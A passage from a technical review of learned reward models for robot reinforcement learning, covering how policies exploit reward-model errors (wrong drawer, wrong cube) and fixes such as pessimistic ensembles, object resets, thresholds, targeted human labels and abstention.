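On the stacking task, the harm depended on where the objects stood. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a block and leave a second cube, the decoy, alone. The starting policy chose a cube mostly by its position. When the decoy was nearly the same red, Robometer scored stacks higher if the cube came from one of the two positions, whichever cube stood there. Luo and colleagues predicted before training that wrong-cube stacks would increase only if the decoy stood in the favoured position. With the decoy there, wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69%. When the two cubes swapped places, they fell from 18% to zero. They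 also fell to zero in a third layout, in which training mixed near-red and blue decoys, so testing Robometer in only one of the last two layouts would have missed the problem.

### The minimum of the two models

Robometer and RoboReward come from different teams and differ in size and training method, which might make them a good pair for a pessimistic ensemble. Luo and colleagues did not train a policy on the minimum of the two rewards, but one can predict the result from their pre-training check, which compares the average reward of wrong-drawer failures with that of all rollouts.

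For any two scores $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1, the minimum is $a+b$ minus the larger score, and the larger score is at most 1, so $\min(a,b)\ge a+b-1$. Averaging both sides gives a lower limit on the average minimum. The average minimum also can't exceed the smaller of the two models' averages, which gives an upper limit. The last column below shows these calculated limits, and the other figures come from Luo and colleagues.

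| Rollouts of the starting policy | Robometer | RoboReward-8B | Minimum of the two (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong-drawer failures | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.56 to 0.61 |
| Successes | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.59 to 0.64 |
| All rollouts | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.11 to 0.32 |

The minimum of the two scores averages at least 0.56 on wrong-drawer failures and at most 0.32 over all rollouts, so the check still predicts that training would make these failures more common. The same bounds hold for the product of the two scores, so the prediction is the same.

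A lower confidence bound doesn't change the prediction either, whatever its coefficient $c$. The standard deviation of two scores is half the difference between them, which equals their mean minus their minimum. On wrong-drawer failures, the mean of the two models' scores averages 0.78 and the minimum at least 0.56, so the standard deviation averages at most 0.22. Over all rollouts, the mean averages 0.555 and the minimum at most 0.32, so the standard deviation averages at least 0.235. The average penalty is therefore smaller for wrong-drawer failures than for rollouts overall, and raising $c$ increases their reward advantage.

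These predictions hold only for training that stays fairly close to the starting policy, because the averages don't determine the highest individual scores. The averages also don't show what would happen with a reward that thresholds the minimum. Still, the check was right for each model separately, and it would be surprising if combining them removed an error that both make.

A third model that could tell the drawers apart would help, because only one member has to give the failure a low score to lower the minimum, but it would also have to recognise successes. *RoboReward* includes examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained on robot data. The model gave 5 out of 5 to a rollout that ended with a toy monkey still held above the towel it belonged on, and 2 out of 5 to one in which the robot succeeded in pulling a drawer open. With this model in the ensemble, taking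 the minimum would lower the reward for that success. The examples don't show whether the model would have detected the wrong drawer.

### Why the verifier worked

The verifier in Luo and colleagues' earlier comparison was a useful member of this kind. It gave very low scores to failures involving the wrong drawer. A product of two numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed either of them, so multiplying the verifier's score by Robometer's gave a very low result even when Robometer scored the wrong drawer highly.

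The verifier did as well alone as it did combined with Robometer because Robometer added little. On the rollouts from that study, the verifier ranked a success above a wrong-drawer failure 86% of the time. Robometer did so only 37% of the time, and the product of their scores did so 83% of the time. Robometer ranked successes above the other failures 96% of the time, but most of those failures had made little progress, and the verifier could presumably spot them too.

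The verifier is a far simpler model than Robometer. It has a single layer of weights, applied to 256 numbers that summarise what the policy's own two cameras recorded at the start and near the end of a rollout. Robometer uses a separate third camera. The different views may have helped the verifier, though its labelled examples of exploitation are the more likely reason. Luo and colleagues didn't test the two explanations separately, but in either case the verifier had information that Robometer lacked.

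### Removing the misleading evidence

Luo and colleagues also found a fix that needs no labels or second model. After each simulated rollout, they reset the objects that the instruction doesn't mention to their starting positions, re-render the video frames and give them to Robometer. If the arm opened the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer as it was at the start, with the middle drawer still closed.

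On the drawer task, this lowered Robometer's average score for wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new average of 0.27 over all rollouts. The average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. The check therefore predicted no increase in wrong-drawer failures. In three training runs, these failures changed by only 1.9 points, while success rose by 14.1 points, about as much as with the simulator's own measure.

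In the stacking layout where Robometer had done the most harm, wrong-cube stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the ordinary Robometer policies, with about the same success rate. Moving the objects back made the difference, since rendering the frames again without doing so didn't help.

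A stricter rule gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm. The starting policy succeeded in 88 of 512 rollouts, but in 85 of those successes it had also moved another drawer by more than 1 mm. The rule therefore turned nearly all of the successes into false negatives, and training on it lowered the number of successes to 25.

The repair requires a simulator that can move objects back, and knowledge of which objects the instruction names. It removes only the reward for moving the wrong object. If a memory module lay across its slot but looked flush to the camera, the reset would leave it there because the instruction names it, and the reward model would give the new frames the same high score.

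## Combining ensembles with new labels, thresholds and abstention

When every member of an ensemble misclassifies the same failure as a success, only evidence from outside the ensemble can correct the reward. In robot learning, this evidence usually comes from a person who labels images. Two recent robot systems rely on such labels and a single success classifier for each task, without an ensemble.

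### One classifier trained on difficult failures

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe a system called HIL-SERL in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. For each task, a person steers the robot by remote control for about five minutes to collect around 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. If the classifier trained on them makes false positives or false negatives, the team collects more examples of those cases. The finished classifier is usually more than 95% accurate on an evaluation set. The robot receives a positive reward when the classifier detects success and zero otherwise.

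Two classifiers with 95% accuracy can make very different errors. If the evaluation set has the same mix of successes and failures as the training set, a classifier that accepts 6% of failures but no other wrong labels has 95% accuracy, and so does one that rejects 30% of successes but accepts no failures.

The policies still reached a 100% success rate on every task, in most cases after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. On memory module insertion, a policy that imitated the same amount of human data succeeded only 29% of the time. But an operator watched the training and took over whenever the robot got stuck or headed for a bad state. The operator may have interrupted many attempts that would have led to false successes, so the results don't show how well the classifier would work unsupervised.

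*PAKT* follows the same procedure. Its classifier is a small two-layer network on top of a frozen ResNet-10, an image network pretrained on ImageNet photos. Each task has about 1,500 success images and 3,000 failure images. The failures deliberately include half-finished insertions, unevenly seated parts and a memory module touching the wrong slot. The final policies succeeded in 98% of trials on the memory task, averaged over five training runs, and in 99% or 100% on the other three tasks. People also intervened during policy training.

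The operator labels successes by holding a button, and every frame recorded during the hold counts as a success. If the operator presses half a second early and the system stores ten frames a second, five frames showing an unfinished task are labeled as successes. Every member of an ensemble trained on these labels would learn the mistake.

PAKT's pessimistic ensemble consists of two value functions, so it does little against a failure that the classifier rewards every time.

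### What a threshold of 0.85 assumes

A simple cost calculation shows when PAKT's threshold makes sense. Suppose the score $p$ is the true probability of success, a false reward costs $C_{FP}$, and refusing a real success costs $C_{FN}$. Giving the reward has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$, and refusing it costs $p\,C_{FN}$. The reward is worth giving when

$$p>\frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

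A threshold of 0.85 is therefore right for a designer who considers a false reward 5.7 times as harmful as a refused success.

The calculation holds only if successes are as common during training as they were among the labelled images. If their share changes from $f$ to $f'$ but successes and failures otherwise look the same as before, the correct probability $p'$ follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{f'/(1-f')}{f/(1-f)}$$

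One third of PAKT's labelled images are successes ($f = 1/3$). If one in a thousand visited states is a success, an image that scores 0.85 is a real success only 1.1% of the time, compared with 92% if half of the visited states are successes. A threshold of 0.85 is so far too lenient for a robot that almost never succeeds, but quite safe for one that often does. Demonstrations and human corrections help because they make successes common from the start.

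### A higher threshold or more members

Raising the threshold on one classifier and adding members to an ensemble remove different mistakes. The scores below are invented.

| Image | One classifier | Lowest of five | Reward: one above 0.5 | Reward: one above 0.85 | Reward: lowest above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, familiar view | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Success, latch half hidden | 0.75 | 0.68 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
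| Success, new camera angle | 0.92 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Failure, module slightly too high | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Failure, module across the slot | 0.99 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Failure, module in the wrong slot | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The higher threshold removes a failure with an uncertain score, but it also rejects a success that is hard to see. The ensemble removes a failure that one classifier scores at 0.99 and another scores low, but it also rejects a success that looks unfamiliar. Requiring the lowest score to exceed 0.85 removes both failures, but then only the familiar success earns a reward. The module in the wrong slot still passes every test in the table. PAKT addresses the cause by labeling examples of exactly this failure.

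Some reward models can't reliably separate successes from failures at any threshold. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 reward models on 1,117 videos of real robots. Some videos showed failures in which the robot made the right motions without the required effect, or moved an object to the wrong place. TOPReward and two other models gave at least half of these failures a final score at least as high as that of the median completed attempt at the same task. A threshold at that median would reject half of the completed attempts and still accept at least half of these failures. Few of these failures scored that high with Robometer, so a threshold would work better with that model, although the drawer experiments show that it can still fail badly on a particular task.

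### Counting every visited state as a failure

VICE, the algorithm MURAL builds on, counts every state the policy visits as a failure, so it gets new labels without asking anyone.

Suppose the classifier trains on equal numbers of success examples and visited states. If a kind of image makes up a share $g$ of the success examples and a share $v$ of the visited states, the best possible score for it is

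$$\frac{g}{g+v}$$

No success example shows the module lying across the slot, so $g=0$ and the score falls to zero once the policy has reached that state and the classifier has retrained. This removes the false success even if every ensemble member would have accepted it.

Real successes also lose reward as the policy visits them more often. If all the success examples show one view of the seated module, that view scores 0.99 when it makes up 1% of visited states and 0.67 when it makes up half, which is still well above most failures. The greater danger is a real success with the gripper tilted in a way that no example shows. In that case $g=0$, so VICE pushes the score to zero, just as it does for a false success.

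More success examples reduce this risk, but Singh and colleagues report that the original method typically needed about 50,000 of them for tasks judged from images, along with millions of steps of experience. Their version draws its failure examples from a stored record of everything the robot has done, which makes training much faster. The record also keeps old mistakes, so a false success still counts as a failure after the policy has stopped producing it.

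### Asking a person about the highest scores

Singh and colleagues also have the robot ask a user for labels. At fixed intervals, it shows the user the image with the highest success score since the last question and asks whether the task is done. They also tried asking about the image on which the classifier was least certain, but this worked less well. A policy is trained to get high scores, so the mistakes it can exploit are among the images with high scores. An uncertain image is often a failure that doesn't matter.

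The method was tested on a real robot arm with only camera images as input. Each task started with 80 success examples. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

| Task | Training time | Questions | Fixed classifier | Questions only | VICE only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 1.5 hours | 25 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 4 hours | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
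| Put a book on a shelf | 3 hours | 75 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The user labelled fewer than one in 200 of the images the robot collected. With only ten trials, an observed success rate of 60% is consistent with a true rate from about 26% to 88%, so the differences between the middle columns are uncertain. The difference between the fixed classifier and the combined method is clear on all three tasks. In simulation, with five training runs for each method and ten success examples, the combined method also did best overall. On a door-opening task, it reached nearly 100% success, while the fixed classifier failed in four of its five runs.

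The formula for VICE suggests why questions and automatic failure labels work well together. Suppose the policy's successes with a tilted gripper make up 10% of visited states. They score zero until someone labels them. One positive answer adds one image to the 80 examples and raises the score to 0.11, while ten positive answers raise it to 0.53. A network that generalises well between similar images would need fewer answers, but one may not be enough to correct the score of a success that the policy reaches often.

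Asking the user about the highest-scoring images can also uncover errors that all the members of an ensemble share. If five members all give the wrong slot a score of 0.96 or more, it soon comes up as the top-scoring image, and the user's answer corrects all five. With a pessimistic ensemble, it is natural to ask about the image with the highest cautious reward, since the policy seeks that reward.

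### Letting disagreement choose the questions

Singh and colleagues suggest that measuring the classifier's uncertainty, for example with a Bayesian neural network, could reduce the number of questions. Li and Silver (2023) did something similar with ensembles in simulation, in *Embodied Active Learning of Relational State Abstractions for Bilevel Planning*. Their robot had to learn when statements such as "this block covers that target" are true, so that it could plan with them. For each kind of statement, it trained ten small networks on the objects' positions and other features, starting with one true and one false example.

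The robot averages the ten predictions for each statement and asks an expert about it if the entropy of the average exceeds 0.05. If the entropy uses natural logarithms, the robot asks unless the average is below about 0.9% or above about 99.1%. It also simulates several possible action sequences and carries out the one that leads through the most uncertain states. For example, in the block task it learns to place blocks half over a target because it can't yet classify those cases.

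Over ten random seeds in each of three environments, this robot solved about as many test tasks as one that asked about everything, and it asked far fewer questions. In the simplest environment, 84% of its questions were about whether a block covered a target, the hardest of the three statements to judge there. Replacing the ten networks with one made the results much worse. In this experiment, the average of ten networks was a useful guide to uncertainty, unlike a single network, which Singh and colleagues had also found to be a poor one.

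Li and Silver increased the spread of the random starting weights, which made the networks disagree more on unfamiliar inputs. With too large a spread, some networks failed to learn even the labelled examples, and disagreement from such networks is noise. Li and Silver settled on a standard deviation of 1, checked whether training had converged, and restarted it up to five times if it had not.

A robot that chooses questions by entropy can also waste them on images in which the gripper hides the latch, where more labels don't help. Choosing questions by mutual information avoids this. Li and Silver suggest a measure of this kind for experts who make mistakes. In their test with 5% of answers wrong, the robot asked many more questions and still solved fewer tasks.

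Selecting images for labeling by disagreement or entropy misses errors that all members make with confidence. If all ten networks give the wrong slot a score of 0.995, the entropy is below the limit and the robot receives the reward without a label request. Selecting by high score can catch these errors, but it rarely picks real successes that the ensemble rejects. It makes sense to divide the label requests between images with the highest pessimistic rewards, to find false successes, and images with a high average score and strong disagreement, to find rejected successes. Each round should include at most one image per rollout, or the requests will go to near-copies of the same frame.

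### Rewarding only confident progress

Without more labels, a system can withhold reward when its judgement is unreliable. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RARM*, do this with a model that compares a robot's recent movements with a single successful demonstration. The method cuts the demonstration into overlapping clips of five frames. Clip $r_j$ gets a progress value $q_j$ between 0 and 1 according to its position in the demonstration. During training, the model finds the demonstration clip that best matches the robot's latest clip $c_t$ and gives the match a score $m(c_t,r_j)$. The progress estimate is then

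$$p_t=\begin{cases}q_j & \text{if } m(c_t,r_j)\ge\delta_j \text{ and } q_j>p_{t-1}\\ p_{t-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The robot receives a reward of 1 whenever $p_t$ rises and 0 at every other step. The method sets each threshold $\delta_j$ in advance by comparing the demonstration with itself, so it needs no examples of failure. A poor match does not change the estimate, and returning to an earlier stage gives no reward.

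With the confidence threshold, the failed attempt in one pair of cloth-folding videos collected half as much reward as the successful one. Without the threshold, it collected nearly twice as much as the successful one. Yang and colleagues also varied the threshold in two simulated tasks, with five training runs each. The policies got worse both when the threshold was removed, which let unreliable matches through, and when it was too strict, which blocked real progress. This is fairly direct evidence that both too little and too much caution can harm a policy.

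Policies were trained on a real two-armed robot for 90 rollouts, then each was tested in 30 trials. On clothes folding, RARM led to 25 successes, compared with 9 for Robometer and 7 for a reward given only at success. On handing an object from one arm to the other, RARM led to 23 successes, Robometer to 5 and the success-only reward to 14. Robometer did considerably worse than the success-only reward on this second task, even though it gave more frequent feedback. These comparisons change the whole reward model, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the confidence threshold.

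The method has gaps that a robot could exploit. It records the highest progress reached, so the robot keeps the reward it has earned even if it then drops the object. The reward also depends on the number of advances, not their size, so a robot that moves through every clip can earn more than one that skips ahead. And the threshold applies to a single model's score, which can be high for a wrong state. Yang and colleagues note that contact and grip stability can be hard to judge from colour images. With an ensemble, the method could also require the members to agree on the stage reached, but this would not help with details that the images don't show.

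### "Cannot judge" and "failed"

Liang and colleagues labelled each of their videos by whether its camera view showed enough to judge the task. More than a third of the views gave only partial or insufficient evidence. None of the 27 reward models had an output to indicate that the evidence was incomplete. Most models that compared two images still reported progress when the view showed nothing of the task, and hiding the decisive view lowered accuracy for nearly all of them. ProgressLM, which they describe but did not test, can label a question unanswerable.

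Extra cameras helped more when models were built to accept separate camera images. All five such models did better with a poor main view plus two other cameras than with a good main view alone. A model that received the views tiled into one picture did not improve.

When an image hides the part of the scene that shows whether the task succeeded, ensemble members trained on many such images give it similar middling scores, so the spread of their scores doesn't reveal the problem. Detecting these cases requires an extra output trained on labels that record whether that part is visible.

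The reward for an image that the system can't judge should still be zero. Leaving such rollouts out of training would let the policy raise its average reward by hiding its failures. Suppose a robot succeeds in 60 of 100 rollouts and the camera has a clear view of every one, so the average reward is 0.6. If the robot learns to block the view in 30 of its 40 failures and the system drops those rollouts, the average over the remaining 70 rises to 0.86.

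In the classifier's training data, though, images the ensemble declined to judge must not be labelled as failures. If the system retrains on them with that label, every member learns to reject the successes among them, and they lose the disagreement that could have prompted the system to ask for a label. The images should stay unlabelled until a person, another camera or a force sensor shows whether the robot succeeded.

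### Choosing among several attempts

A success classifier can also select the best of $N$ attempts or proposed actions without training the policy, but its errors still matter. Liang and colleagues cite a study in which an unsuitable model for choosing actions cut a policy's success rate in simulation to less than a fifth on deliberately difficult instructions. They also found that the most reliable models chose well. For three of them, selecting the attempt with the highest final score gave the most complete attempt at a task at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half for a random pick.

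How cautious the classifier should be depends on $N$. Suppose each attempt succeeds 20% of the time, and the program picks at random among the attempts that the classifier accepts, or among all of them if it accepts none. A lenient classifier accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures. A strict one accepts 60% and 2%. If the classifier's errors are independent between attempts, the chosen attempt succeeds this often:

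| Attempts | Lenient classifier | Strict classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54% | 50% |
| 20 | 69% | 84% |

With five attempts, the strict classifier too often accepts none. With twenty, there are usually enough real successes for it to accept one, and the lenient classifier's false positives become the main problem. Even with unlimited attempts, the lenient classifier can't do better than 69%, because only that share of the attempts it accepts are real successes.

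Averages like these depend on calibrated error rates for the attempts the policy actually makes. If the 10% rate of accepted failures was measured on easy failures and the true rate is 30%, the limit drops from 69% to 43%.

### A procedure for one task

For a task such as seating a memory module, the methods fit together in five steps. No study seems to have tested the whole sequence.

1. Build members that can make different mistakes. Train perhaps five classifiers on the same labels, with difficult failures among them, and vary the backbone or the camera as well as the random seed. Check that each member fits the labels. The advantage of different pretraining comes from language models, and the advantage of ten networks over one from Li and Silver's simulations. Evidence from robot policies trained on camera images is missing.

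2. Score the initial policy's rollouts before training. Have a person label a few hundred and sort the failures by type. If the average cautious reward for one type exceeds the average over all rollouts, add labels for that type. This check predicted well in *CriticHack*, though not with a pessimistic ensemble.

3. Set the threshold and the penalty by both error rates. Suppose the person has labelled 60 successes and 240 failures that no member trained on. A lenient setting accepts 54 successes and 24 failures, a middle one 45 and 5, and a strict one 15 and 1. Going from lenient to middle removes 19 false rewards for 9 real ones. Going from middle to strict removes only 4 for 30, so the middle setting is the sensible choice. RARM's tests support the search for a middle setting, but they used one model's confidence.

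4. Audit high-reward rollouts during training. Ask about the highest cautious rewards to find exploitation early, and about strong disagreements to recover refused successes. Also label about 30 rewarded rollouts chosen at random in each round, since the highest scores alone can't give a fair estimate of the error rate. If 10% of the rewarded rollouts are false successes, 30 labels will include at least one of them 96% of the time. The robot experiments by Singh and colleagues are good evidence for asking about the highest scores. The use of disagreement to find refused successes is untested on such rewards.

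5. Add the new labels, retrain every member and recompute the stored rewards. Singh and colleagues store the images and actions without rewards and calculate the reward afresh at each update, so a corrected classifier immediately changes what the robot learns from old experience. Their results support retraining a single classifier in this way. For an ensemble, the error rates from step 3 need measuring again after each round, because members that have learned from the same new labels will agree more often, and the old penalty may then be too weak.
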